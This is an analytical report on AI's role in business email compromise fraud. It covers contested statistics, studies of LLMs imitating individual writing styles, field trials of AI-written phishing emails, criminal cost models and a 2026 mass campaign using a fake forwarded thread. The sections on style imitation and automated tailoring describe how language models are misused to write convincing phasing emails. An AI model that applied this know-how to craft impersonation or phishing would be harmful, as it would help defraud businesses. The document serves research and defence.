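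The two companies may not be counting the same thing. According to BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated*, VIPRE thought that AI had likely created the entire message "in some instances", which suggests that the 40 percent includes emails that AI only partly wrote. VIPRE also seems to define BEC very broadly. It classed 49 percent of the 226 million spam emails it detected as BEC, or about 111 million, while IC3 received 21,442 BEC complaints in all of 2024. Most attempts fail and many victims never report, but a category that large must include a great many messages that never came close to producing a payment.

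The 82.6 percent figure comes from KnowBe4, which sells security training, and covers phishing emails in general. It should not be applied to BEC, because the AI share varies by type of email. In the Columbia and Barracuda data, it was more than three times as high for spam as for BEC.

Both companies, like Barracuda, sell protection against the threat they are measuring, and Barracuda recommends AI-enabled detection in its blog post. The 14 percent estimate is preferable because academics outside the company helped produce it, using a method others can criticize, and a computer science conference accepted the paper. Such an estimate is hard to use without a false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly labels 30 percent of human-written emails as AI would report a 30 percent AI share in a mailbox with no AI text.

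Even the careful estimate has been misreported. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that AI generates over half of "all spam and malicious emails", but the researchers found this only for spam. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

### From a share of emails to a share of losses

The 14 percent is a share of emails sent, nearly all of which earn the criminal nothing, while the $3.05 billion comes from the few that worked. Multiplying the two therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of losses from AI-related BEC. The result, about $427 million, is fourteen times the FBI's figure.

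To get from one to the other, one needs to know how much money an average AI-written email brings in compared with a human-written one. Call this ratio *r*. It combines how often the emails succeed with how much they steal when they do. If *a* is the share of emails that AI wrote, then:

AI-written share of losses = (*a* × *r*) ÷ (*a* × *r* + 1 − *a*)

With *a* at 14 percent, AI's share of losses is also 14 percent only if *r* is 1. If AI-written emails bring in half as much on average as human-written ones, the share is 7.5 percent, and if they bring in twice as much, it is 25 percent. To match the FBI's 1 percent, they would have to bring in about one-sixteenth as much. That seems unlikely, and it seems more likely that most victims of AI-written emails never mentioned AI. But nobody has measured *r* for real BEC.

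*r* may well differ from 1. The most lucrative frauds often involve a hijacked mailbox and a large invoice that the victim already plans to pay, so the criminal may need to write only a few lines. If AI-written emails are more common in low-effort, high-volume attempts, *r* is below 1. It could be above 1 if better English helps a criminal keep up a long exchange with a suspicious finance department.

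Even an accurate figure for the share of losses from AI-written emails would not show how much of the loss AI caused, because a criminal without a chatbot could still write the email, copy an old one or pay someone to write it. If 14 percent of the emails are AI-written and they bring in as much as the human-written ones they replace, they account for 14 percent of losses, but AI adds nothing to the total. If they bring in twice as much, the same 14 percent of emails accounts for 25 percent of losses, but only half of that, or about 12 percent of the total, is extra money. If criminals would not have sent those emails at all without AI, then AI caused all the losses from them.

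Another approach is to look for the extra harm in the overall numbers. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that if language models had made phishing much more effective, reported attacks should have jumped after ChatGPT's release. But counts from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, seemed to remain stable. The paper acknowledges that adoption may be gradual, in which case the increase would come later.

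The FBI's phishing figures are harder to interpret. Complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. Changes that large may reflect how people report phishing and how IC3 classifies it more than what criminals are doing.

BEC losses grew by 3 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the AI-written share of BEC emails was rising. This is some evidence against a dramatic effect so far, but not strong evidence, because companies and banks were also trying to stop these payments, and losses might have fallen without AI.

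## How AI imitates a known person's writing

A language model can improve a fraudulent email in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can write fluent, error-free business prose, fit the content to the recipient's job and current dealings, and imitate how a particular person writes. The evidence for the third is much weaker than for the other two.

### Fluency, fit and style

Any current chatbot can write a polite payment request in correct English without information about the people involved. A criminal who wants to fit the email to its recipient needs facts, such as who owes whom, how much, and when the money is due. Imitating a particular person's style requires samples of that person's writing.

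In the earlier invented example, Dunmore Builders owes Kellet Lumber $48,000 for roof timbers. Suppose that Kellet's accounts clerk is called Jo and writes quick, chatty emails. The same two-line message could then take three forms:

- Fluent: "Please note that our bank details have changed. Kindly send your next payment to the account shown on the attached invoice."
- Fluent and fitted to Dunmore: "Please note that our bank details have changed since we delivered your roof timbers. Kindly send Friday's payment of $48,000 to the account shown on the attached invoice."
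- Fitted to Dunmore and in Jo's style: "Morning! Sorry again about the late timbers, and now we've gone and changed banks too. Can Fridays 48k go to the acct on the attached? Thx, Jo"

The first version could go to any customer of any company. The second makes sense only to Dunmore, and a criminal would probably need access to a mailbox to write it. The third adds almost no business facts, but it would be hard to write without having read Jo's emails. A model also has to write worse English than usual to produce it.

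The FBI describes chat generators that produce "official-sounding emails mimicking a company's CEO or other officials". The passage doesn't mention writing samples or personal habits, and an email can sound official without sounding like a particular person, so "mimicking" may not mean copying someone's style. Elsewhere in its section on AI, the FBI mentions "personalized conversations", which is closer to tailoring the content.

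AI can tailor a phishing email to its recipient without copying anyone's writing style. In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026) generated 14,672 targeted phishing emails from the public profiles of 681 people. One example is a conference invitation matched to a researcher's interests. The model needed information about the recipient but no writing samples. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalized phishing, participants supplied the name of a coworker. Some messages mentioned that coworker, but none posed as them. Such studies therefore test tailored content and provide little evidence about whether AI can sound like a colleague.

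### How a model picks up a style

A language model predicts each piece of text from the text before it. If that text includes ten of Jo's emails and all ten open with "Morning!", the model is much more likely to open the eleventh the same way. The same happens with a repeated sign-off. Both are easy to imitate because they appear in the same place in each email.

Other habits are scattered through the samples. Jo may write short sentences, prefer "acct" to "account", and apologize before asking for anything. Nobody has to list these habits for the model, because each one slightly changes its predictions. The samples don't change the model itself, and the effect disappears once they are removed.

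Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a person's messages, so that it writes with that person's habits by default. It takes more data and skill, but not much of either. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found that a small model fine-tuned on 500 examples could match or beat much stronger models that had only seen a sample conversation.

A model also has its own writing patterns, which interfere with its imitation of the samples. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found that GPT-4o's imitations used a more varied vocabulary, with less repetition, than the writing of the people it was imitating.

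Imitators can also copy a visible feature of someone's writing more easily than the way that person uses it. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then posed as her in emails to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. The emails fooled some recipients for a time, but forensic linguists could tell that the two used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

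### Public text and hijacked mailboxes

A chief executive may have published interviews, posts and letters to shareholders, although other people may have edited or written them. An accounts clerk has probably published little or nothing about work. Public writing is also a poor guide to how someone emails a colleague. Jo might write a careful post for Kellet's website and still sign her emails "Thx".

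A hijacked mailbox contains useful samples of its owner's writing, including emails to the person the criminal wants to deceive. Jo's mailbox would show how she greets Dunmore's bookkeeper and how she usually asks for money. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) suggests that an intruder could use a model to extract the topics and style of the victim's conversations with a given contact. According to the paper, this threat is likely viable already, because models can write successful phishing emails when they have enough context about a target. That success is better evidence that models can tailor an email's content to its target than that they can copy a person's style.

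A criminal who has broken into an email account has the best samples of its owner's writing, but has less need to imitate it because a reply in a real thread is already convincing. Imitation would matter more to a criminal writing from a lookalike domain, who may have only public text to work from.

### Tests on ordinary people's writing

Researchers usually score imitations with software that compares writing. Authorship attribution identifies the most likely author from a list of candidates, while authorship verification tests whether the same person wrote two texts.

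*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the writing of 400 people. Of these, 150 wrote emails at Enron, the energy company whose messages became public after its collapse, 100 were bloggers, 100 were Reddit users and 50 were journalists. In each test, a model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the person's style. The researchers also gave four of the models the summary without any samples. The table shows the results for one of these four, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attribution succeeds if the software ranks the right person among its top five candidates.

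| Type of writing | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 97% | 88% | 92% |
| Email | 86% | 96% | 29% | 60% |
| Reddit | 53% | 66% | 19% | 36% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% | 20% | 44% |

The 96 percent for email is less alarming than it looks, because the model scored 86 percent without having seen any of the person's writing, when it could not have been imitating their style. The verification software compared each imitation with the email that the summary was based on, so both texts were about the same matter, which probably raised the scores.

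The attribution results are more informative. Five random guesses among 150 people would include the right one about 3 percent of the time. Emails the model wrote from the summary alone scored 29 percent, those it wrote with samples scored 60 percent, and people's real emails scored 80 percent. The samples therefore closed about 60 percent of the gap between generic emails and real ones. Some of that gain may come from subject matter, since the samples also show what a person writes about.

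Two samples worked about as well as ten. Samples on the same topic as the target email made attribution worse, which Wang and colleagues explain by a loss of variety. A criminal who copied only Jo's emails about invoices might have the same problem.

Zeng and Nini got a more negative result with GPT-4o. They used emails from 76 Enron employees, text or chat messages from 46 people, and tweets from 60 Twitter users. The model rewrote a stranger's text in the target's style. Six authorship verification methods scored the rewrites, and most of the scores indicated that someone other than the target had written them. Elaborate instructions worked no better than a single sentence. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by other people, perhaps because they also detected signs of AI.

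The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Zeng and Nini gave the model the same source text for every target within each type of writing, so the subject matter could not reveal the target. They also used established forensic methods, while Wang and colleagues trained their own software. Both studies found email easier to imitate than more casual writing, and the forensic methods' rejections were least confident for emails.

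However, Zeng and Nini used a version of the Enron emails without signatures, routine greetings or sign-offs. That is reasonable in a test of deeper style, but these are among the easiest things to copy, and a bookkeeper would see them in a fraudulent email. The test probably underestimates how familiar an imitation would look to its recipient.

Newer models did not do much better in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), which tested six models on imitating 100 Amazon reviewers. For each reviewer, the models received three reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and had to write one about a different kind of product. Software converted each text into numbers that represent its style and measured how far apart the texts were. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the person's real reviews was below a cutoff chosen to separate pairs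 of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Gemini led largely because it copied whole sentences from the samples, even when told not to. The researchers count this as plagiarism rather than imitation, but a criminal could still use the copied sentences, which would sound like Jo because Jo wrote them.

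Gupta and Ishihara found that consistent writers were generally easier to imitate, so their choice of the 100 most consistent from a pool of 2,144 reviewers favored the models. An unusual style made no reliable difference. The tests ran in December 2025 and January 2026, so they do not cover models released since then.

Shi and colleagues asked people to judge their models' imitations, which none of these three studies did. The judges were acquaintances of the 12 people imitated, and they took part in three-minute text chats. The best fine-tuned model passed as the real person in 44 percent of chats, compared with 25 percent for the best model that worked only from a sample conversation and stored memories. The models without fine-tuning were often too polished and enthusiastic. The fine-tuned ones sounded more natural but sometimes changed the subject abruptly, and questions about current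 events or the person's surroundings exposed both kinds.

### Why a short payment request needs little style

The fitted version of the message to Dunmore has 28 words, while the Amazon reviews were about 700 words each. A short message gives a model few chances to get someone's style wrong and a reader little text in which to spot a mistake. Payment requests are also formulaic, so many people would write nearly the same one.

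In a short message, the greeting and sign-off are a large part of the style. If Jo always writes "Morning!", "Dear Sir" would look odd. A criminal can avoid that mistake by reading one of Jo's emails, so AI adds very little here.

The recipient also has to know the sender's style to notice that it is wrong. In the chat experiment by Shi and colleagues, even friends and siblings struggled to spot the imitation if they rarely texted the person. A bookkeeper who hears from the chief executive twice a year is in a similar position. Discussing their own low success rates, Gupta and Ishihara suggest that deceiving a reader may be considerably easier than getting past verification software.

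Style, like the general quality of the writing, matters more when the exchange is long or the request is unusual. If a bookkeeper emails the chief executive every day, a demand from the executive for a secret transfer would be much harder to fake convincingly than a routine notice of new bank details.

### A taxonomy of AI-generated phishing

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reviewed 56 studies of AI-generated phishing and sorted the methods by which part of the process the attacker controls. It calls the nine categories "stages", although they have no fixed order and one attack can combine several.

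| Group | Stage | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Request and interaction | Task | The direct request for a phishing text |
| | Role and framing | The role or purpose that the request presents to the model |
| | Context | The scenario and the kind of persuasion |
| | Target information | Facts about the recipient, real or invented |
| | Interaction | The division of a request across several exchanges |
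| Output | Output properties | The wording, often to avoid detection |
| | Communication | The form that reaches the victim, such as a live conversation |
| Workflow and model | Workflow | Automated rounds of writing, testing and revision |
| | Model | The model itself, for example through training on phishing emails |

A simple request is enough to produce fluent text, but fitting the content to a target depends mainly on context and information about the target. No stage specifically covers copying a real person's style, although control of communication can include choosing a persona and tone. This may be partly because the researchers searched for work on phishing, while much of the research on style imitation comes from forensic linguistics.

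When a criminal knows little about the recipient, a model can make up a plausible background and write an email that looks personal. Chen and colleagues found no good evidence on whether invented details work as well as real ones. They probably don't for a payment request. A model could guess that a builder owes money for timber, but a wrong amount or due date might prompt a phone call that exposes the fraud.

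Most of the studies assess whether the output looks like convincing phishing, and fewer measure whether anyone clicks, reveals information or pays. Chen and colleagues warn against treating fluent writing as proof that an attack works.

### Translation, replies and invented threads

AI translation mostly makes an email more fluent. A criminal with poor English can draft a request in another language and have a model translate it into correct business English, which fits Barracuda's view that criminals mainly use AI to refine their emails. It is less clear whether a model can carry a person's style from one language to another, because the studies by Wang, Zeng and Gupta and their coauthors all used English text.

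Replies are harder for a criminal to prepare in advance. When Dunmore's bookkeeper asks whether the change of bank is permanent, the answer has to be quick and consistent with what the criminal has already written. A model that has the whole thread can draft that answer in seconds. It can also keep the tone steady over several days, even if different gang members take turns handling the conversation.

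A longer conversation also lets a scammer spread out persuasion that a single email has to fit into one message. Chen and colleagues compared AI-generated phishing emails with scripts for voice scams. In the multi-turn scripts, appeals to authority were strong from the start, but offers of help became much more common from the third turn onward. The comparison used research datasets rather than recordings of real frauds, and it did not include email conversations.

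The questions that exposed the models in the chat experiment would not always work against a BEC criminal. Someone reading Jo's mailbox may know that she is at the dentist on Thursday. A question about something Jo and the bookkeeper discussed only by phone would be safer.

An invented thread is a set of fake earlier messages below a new one. For example, a criminal could send Dunmore's bookkeeper a fake forwarded exchange in which the owner and a supplier have already agreed on a payment. Anyone can type the earlier messages, and email authentication checks only where the new message came from. A model makes it easier to write several people's parts and keep the dates and amounts consistent.

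There is little evidence on how well this works. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of a different field, mentions a 2023 article about an AI-written exchange in which executives seemed to discuss hiding financial deficits. According to the survey, the fake leak lowered the company's share price, but its summary of the article does not name the company. The aim of the leak was not to divert a payment.

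An invented thread needs even less stylistic accuracy than a direct imitation if the recipient has never seen the supposed participants write to each other. Dunmore's bookkeeper could check their own mailbox for a thread that supposedly included them, but would have to ask the owner about one that didn't.

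## Experiments on how often AI-written emails deceive people

Researchers have sent AI-written phishing emails to thousands of people who did not know which messages were tests. The emails drew about as many clicks as professionally written ones, and tailoring them to each recipient raised the click rate. But in one large trial, emails that an expert tailored by hand were more than twice as effective as AI-written ones. The trials measured clicks and, in one case, whether people typed data into a fake page. BEC succeeds only when somebody sends money, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

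### The 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers

The most quoted figures come from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 54 percent of people who received a fully automated AI email clicked a link in it, the same share as for emails written by human experts. For control emails, the share was 12 percent.

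The team recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The volunteers gave their university and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers then split them at random into four groups of about 25, each of which got a different kind of email:

- For the automated emails, an AI agent searched the web for each person and wrote a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then wrote an email to match, such as an invitation to collaborate that mentioned the recipient's latest paper.
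- A second AI group got emails made the same way, except that a person could correct the profile or the text. This raised the click rate only to 56 percent.
- The experts wrote one email for their whole group, in which an invented academic invited students from any field to apply for research assistant jobs.
- The control was a piece of spam that the researchers had edited until email programs stopped blocking it. It advertised an eight-week research workshop that cost $320.

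The control email makes the AI look more effective than it should. Many people will ignore an advertisement that asks for $320, whoever wrote it. The control email as printed also gives a start date of February 2024, while the sample emails for the other groups have deadlines in November 2024, so the workshop may already have been over when the email arrived. The gap between 12 and 54 percent therefore reflects both tailoring and a more attractive offer. The expert email contained almost no personal detail and still reached 54 percent, which suggests that the offer explains much of the gap.

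The groups were also very small. Of the 26 people sent automated emails, 14 clicked, compared with 13 of the 24 sent expert-written emails and 3 of the 26 in the control group. With so few people, the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 percent. A formatting mistake in 11 of the 24 expert-written emails extended the link over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The experiment shows that AI could write effective phishing emails, but it can't establish that AI had caught up with experts.

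Only 60 of the 101 volunteers claimed the gift card or clicked a link. Some of the others may never have seen their email, which would make the measured rates too low. But people who have just signed up for emails about their interests are probably more willing than usual to open one and click.

Later papers have cited these results without some of this context. Chen and colleagues give the same 54 and 12 percent as the click rates of AI-enabled phishing "operations" and traditional campaigns, which makes the experimental results sound like a measurement of real crime. Liu and colleagues write that AI-generated phishing emails had a higher click rate than manually written ones, although the human experts in the original experiment did just as well as the AI.

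### Emails from a colleague's account

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial on 9,129 employees of a public university. Lateral phishing emails come from inside the victim's organization, usually from a hijacked account, so the trial resembles BEC after an account takeover. The university's security team sent the emails as part of its regular phishing exercises and let them bypass the filters.

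GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. In the first, a supervisor asked an employee to enter information about professional development. The second offered glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse, and the third offered a remote job. The researchers then lightly edited the human versions so that each pair matched in sender, subject, urgency and personal detail. This matching isolates the effect of the writing far better than the 2024 control did.

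| Email | Writer | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | Professional | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor's request | GPT-4 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | Professional | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Eclipse glasses | GPT-4 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Professional | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| All three | Professional | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| All three | GPT-4 | 12.2% | 5.4% |

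GPT-4 did clearly better only with the eclipse email. The paper marks the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but that difference falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold. There was only one email per writer for each subject, so the eclipse result may mean only that GPT-4 happened to produce a better eclipse email.

The supposed sender mattered much more than the writer. The supervisor's request got more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, whoever wrote it. Only 34 of the 463 people who had entered data completed a survey, and they put more weight on the internal address than on urgency. Some had discussed professional development with their real supervisor earlier that day. A false invoice may similarly arrive just when the real one is due.

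Finance employees were about as easy to deceive as employees overall. Of 202 people in finance roles, 12.9 percent clicked and 5.4 percent entered data, compared with 11.5 and 5.1 percent of all employees. In human resources and payroll, six of 42 people clicked and one entered data, but that group is too small to tell us much about payroll staff.

The emails were templates into which the security team could insert names. GPT-4 did not research the recipients, so the trial cannot show how much individual tailoring helps.

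### Personalized emails to university staff in Germany

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested personalized phishing on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. They used only freely available models running on their own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid attention from an AI company. Given an email address, the system downloaded up to five web pages, extracted information about the person, wrote a profile, chose a suitable invented sender and composed an email. The emails were typically about conferences, collaborations and seminars.

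A senior researcher with experience in phishing tailored another 100 emails by hand. The researcher used the same kind of material and the same invented senders, and spent five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing each email. The remaining staff got a generic email, either a password-reset request adapted from an earlier exercise or an AI-written survey invitation.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
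|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0 percent for the AI-tailored emails because they divide clicks by emails sent instead of emails delivered. They conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate, but all the tailored emails went to staff with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. Staff without public information may click less on any email, perhaps because more of their accounts are inactive.

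The researchers also sent each generic email to about 300 people who did have public information. The AI-written email had a click rate of about 7 percent overall, ranging from 5.6 to 7.6 percent depending on how much information was available. The human-written one had a click rate of about 5 percent. AI tailoring therefore seems to raise the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, though some of that increase may not be due to the personal details, since the tailored emails were also about different subjects.

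The result for hand-tailored emails is fairly solid despite the small sample of 99. The true rate is plausibly between 17 and 34 percent, and even 17 percent is well above the AI's rate. However, one skilled writer wrote all 100 emails, and an average criminal might do worse.

The AI-written emails got clicks from 12.7 percent of people with the shortest profiles and 6.3 percent of those with the longest. With longer profiles, the models tended to paraphrase more and stick less closely to specific facts. People with long profiles may also be warier in general. They clicked less often on generic emails too, although that difference could be due to chance. If the models' handling of long profiles was the problem, newer models may have fixed it.

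The university had warned staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, so real campaigns might reach fewer people.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Across these trials, the click rate for AI-written emails ranged from under 4 to 56 percent. These differences are weak evidence of which model wrote better, because the recipients varied from paid volunteers to employees on alert for an exercise, and the emails' topics varied from a survey to a supervisor's request.

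An email's topic alone can greatly affect how many people click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 7,225 undergraduates received imitation phishing emails. On average 13.3 percent clicked, but 37.3 percent did when the email threatened their course registration. The paper also reviews a study of about 62,000 employees of a British public body, in which appeals to authority raised click rates more than urgency did. The supervisor's request at the American university fits that pattern.

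Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, tested AI-written emails and other lures on 36,699 people across several organizations. Czybik and colleagues, summarizing the study, report that click rates exceeded 30 percent in some cases. They also describe an earlier experiment by Heiding and others with 112 participants, in which click rates reached 79 percent for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques and 44 percent for emails written by GPT-4.

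Comparisons within one trial are more useful, and they suggest that AI can match a competent writer on a generic email. They also suggest that tailoring by AI helps, though less than tailoring by an expert. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025. Much stronger ones are available now, so the gap between AI and the expert in Braunschweig may have narrowed or closed.

### From a click to a payment

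Clicking a link takes a second and commits the person to very little. For the fraud to succeed in the invented Dunmore case, the bookkeeper had to change the supplier's bank details and prepare a payment, the owner had to approve it, and the money had to leave the receiving account before anyone tried to recall it. The fraudulent email may not have contained a link.

People drop out at every step, and how many depends on the email's story. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, about half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request went on to enter data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer. A click rate therefore can't reliably predict how many people will take the next step, let alone how many will send money. If an email doubles the clicks, the additional ones may come mostly from curious people who would never have gone further.

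Click experiments are directly relevant to one part of BEC, the theft of a mailbox password. About 5 percent of the university's employees entered data on the fake page. If each of Dunmore's 20 employees had a 5 percent chance of doing the same, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 percent. A criminal may need only one mailbox, although requiring a second proof of identity at login would stop some of these attempts.

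A trial of the payment step would require asking staff to approve false payments, which is awkward to arrange because a convincing test could disrupt real business or embarrass an employee who failed it. Even for ordinary spear phishing, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* cited substantial ethical concerns about testing emails on the people they targeted, and instead had other people rate how suspicious the emails looked. Such ratings are an even less direct measure of payment than clicks are, because someone asked to judge an email reads it more carefully than a busy bookkeeper would.

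### What cheaper tailoring changes

AI can make BEC more profitable without deceiving a larger share of people. In simplified form, the criminal's calculation is:

Expected profit per target = chance of payment × amount kept − cost per target

The amount kept is the stolen money left after helpers take their share. The cost per target covers research and writing, which the criminal must pay for even when the attempt fails.

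The trials measured fairly well how much time and money these emails take. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write to one person by hand, while their automated system used about four cents' worth of computing. In the Braunschweig trial, the manual work took seven minutes and the automated system used less than three cents' worth of computing.

Suppose a criminal can target either small companies, where a successful fraud leaves $4,000 after the helpers take their share, or large ones, where it leaves $60,000. The following numbers are all assumptions. One attempt in 1,000 leads to a payment, with or without AI. Tailoring an email by hand takes half an hour at $20 an hour, or $10 per target. With AI, it costs $0.50 per target, including a quick check by a person.

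| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| Expected profit, small company | −$6.00 | $3.50 |
| Expected profit, large company | $50.00 | $59.50 |
| Smallest amount kept that covers the cost | $10,000 | $500 |

Attacking the small company by hand isn't worth the effort, because an average return of $4 does not cover $10 of work. With AI the attack becomes profitable, even though the emails work no better. The large company was already worth attacking, and the attacker's expected profit from it rises by only 19 percent. Cheaper tailoring therefore matters most for targets that would bring in between $500 and $10,000.

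Small companies are worth targeting with AI even if it is worse at deception than a person. If its emails lead to a payment only half as often, a small company still yields $1.50 per attempt. A large company yields $29.50, well below the $50 from tailoring the email by hand. A criminal would therefore automate emails to small companies and write to large ones personally.

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version of the 2024 experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar model to phishing in general. They estimate that AI can raise profits by up to 50 times in large campaigns. In their middle scenario, with working time valued at a global average wage, automated phishing earns $98 an hour and expert phishing earns $1.20. Almost all of this difference comes from the time spent on each email, which is 30 minutes for the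 expert and one minute for the user of AI. Either kind of email brings in about $1.70 on average.

Several inputs to that estimate are guesses. The researchers found no credible figure for how often a click earns the attacker money, so they borrowed rates from online marketing, where 0.6 to 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. Bethany and colleagues cite a study of actual phishing sites by Oest and others that offers some support for the upper end. It found that at least 7.42 percent of visitors gave up their login details and later suffered fraudulent transactions. Neither the marketing rates nor that study concerned company payments.

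Heiding and colleagues also estimate that building the system takes 260 hours of work, or $16,120, and that a criminal would need between about 2,800 and 46,000 targets to recover that cost. AI coding tools have probably since made such a system much cheaper to build.

The factor of 50 does not apply to BEC. The model assumes a payoff of $136 per victim, while the average reported BEC loss in 2025 was $123,000, so a criminal has little to gain by saving half an hour of writing. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which the researchers say probably makes their profit estimates too high. In BEC, that work can include days of correspondence and moving the money through several accounts.

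### Whether bank accounts are the real limit

Cheaper emails would make little difference if criminals are short of accounts to receive the money. Banks freeze suspicious accounts, and criminals who send ten times as many emails don't get ten times as many replacement accounts.

A shortage of accounts would reduce the profit from small frauds most. Suppose each successful payment in the earlier example uses up an account that costs $3,500 to replace. The criminal then clears only $500 from a successful fraud on a small company. With one success in 1,000 attempts, that is $0.50 per attempt, which covers the cost of the AI-written email but leaves no profit. The large company still yields $56 per attempt. A criminal with few accounts would therefore save them for large payments, while cheap tailoring alone would encourage the opposite.

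There is some evidence that accounts are scarce. Most BEC money moves through banks, and in the Oregon case the criminals directed a payment of more than $6 million to an already frozen account. Criminals with plenty of accounts would have had good reason to use a fresh one for such a large sum, though they may have been careless.

There is little research on the criminals' finances. Heiding and colleagues cite a 2016 simulation by Konradt and others, which suggested that phishing was generally so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would do it. If that is right, something other than a lack of good emails was limiting phishing, but the simulation predates language models and does not examine laundering separately. They also cite a 2025 model by Ding and others, who used 200 real cases to simulate how fraud proceeds move and how banks and police might disrupt them. Such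 a model could help test whether access to bank accounts limits the fraud, but the profit estimates by Heiding and colleagues do not include laundering costs.

The FBI's totals fit more than one explanation. BEC losses grew slowly while AI-written emails became more common, which would make sense if criminals could not handle many more payments. But in 2025 complaints rose and the average loss fell, which looks more like a larger number of smaller frauds. If most of the additional complaints involved completed payments, criminals must have found accounts to receive them. The average loss had also fallen in 2024, when the number of complaints hardly changed, so AI making emails easier to produce is not an obvious cause of the decline.

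The supply of accounts probably limits BEC, which is a good reason to doubt that a fiftyfold fall in the cost of writing would produce anything like a fiftyfold rise in theft. But the evidence is too weak to show that accounts are the main limit, and AI could also ease the shortage by helping criminals recruit unwitting money mules.

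## AI-assisted campaigns and prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Criminals appear to use AI in BEC in at least two ways. In August 2025 the email security company Mimecast described a mass campaign in which criminals attached an invented conversation to a false invoice, and in September 2026 Microsoft described a similar one. In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men over a scheme that relied on phone and video calls and allegedly took $129 million. There is no good evidence in any of these cases that AI copied anyone's writing style.

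### A million emails in three days

Between 3 and 5 August 2026, criminals sent more than a million emails to business users, 87.7 percent of them in the United States. Microsoft detected the campaign and described it on 10 September. The criminals posed as chief executives, finance chiefs and company presidents, and asked the accounts payable departments of those executives' companies for an ACH payment of nearly $50,000.

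Each email began with a short message in which the executive approved "the invoice below" and told the recipient to ask if they needed a PDF. An invoice for a year's subscription to ServiceNow, which sells software for managing internal work, appeared under the signature. It had ServiceNow's logo, an invoice number, a due date and itemized charges, and it named the recipient's company and executive under "billed to". Two "forwarded" emails followed, in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase and how to handle the invoice.

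The preparation that Microsoft could see took only a few days. On 31 July the criminals registered two domains. One added a hyphen and "inc" to ServiceNow's name, and they used it for the president's email address and the contact details on the invoice. They used the other to receive replies. They sent the emails through accounts at several commercial email services. Microsoft lists nine sender addresses, all at domains with no obvious connection to ServiceNow, so a recipient who checked the address as well as the display name could have spotted the mismatch. Microsoft found no evidence that the criminals had broken into ServiceNow or the other organizations they imitated.

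A scammer who emails a million people can't know what each company owes, so he has to name a supplier that many of them might use. ServiceNow is a reasonable guess for a large company, but a firm with 20 employees, like the invented Dunmore Builders, would probably not need a $50,000 software subscription.

The invented thread was also inconsistent. In the older emails, the executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice straight to the accounts department, with "no need to copy me", but the invoice then arrived from the executive. The supposedly forwarded emails also lacked the header details that email programs normally include and were not indented like earlier messages in a real thread.

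Microsoft does not report whether anybody paid. Some of the emails apparently reached inboxes, because it describes removing messages after delivery.

### Threads assembled by a program

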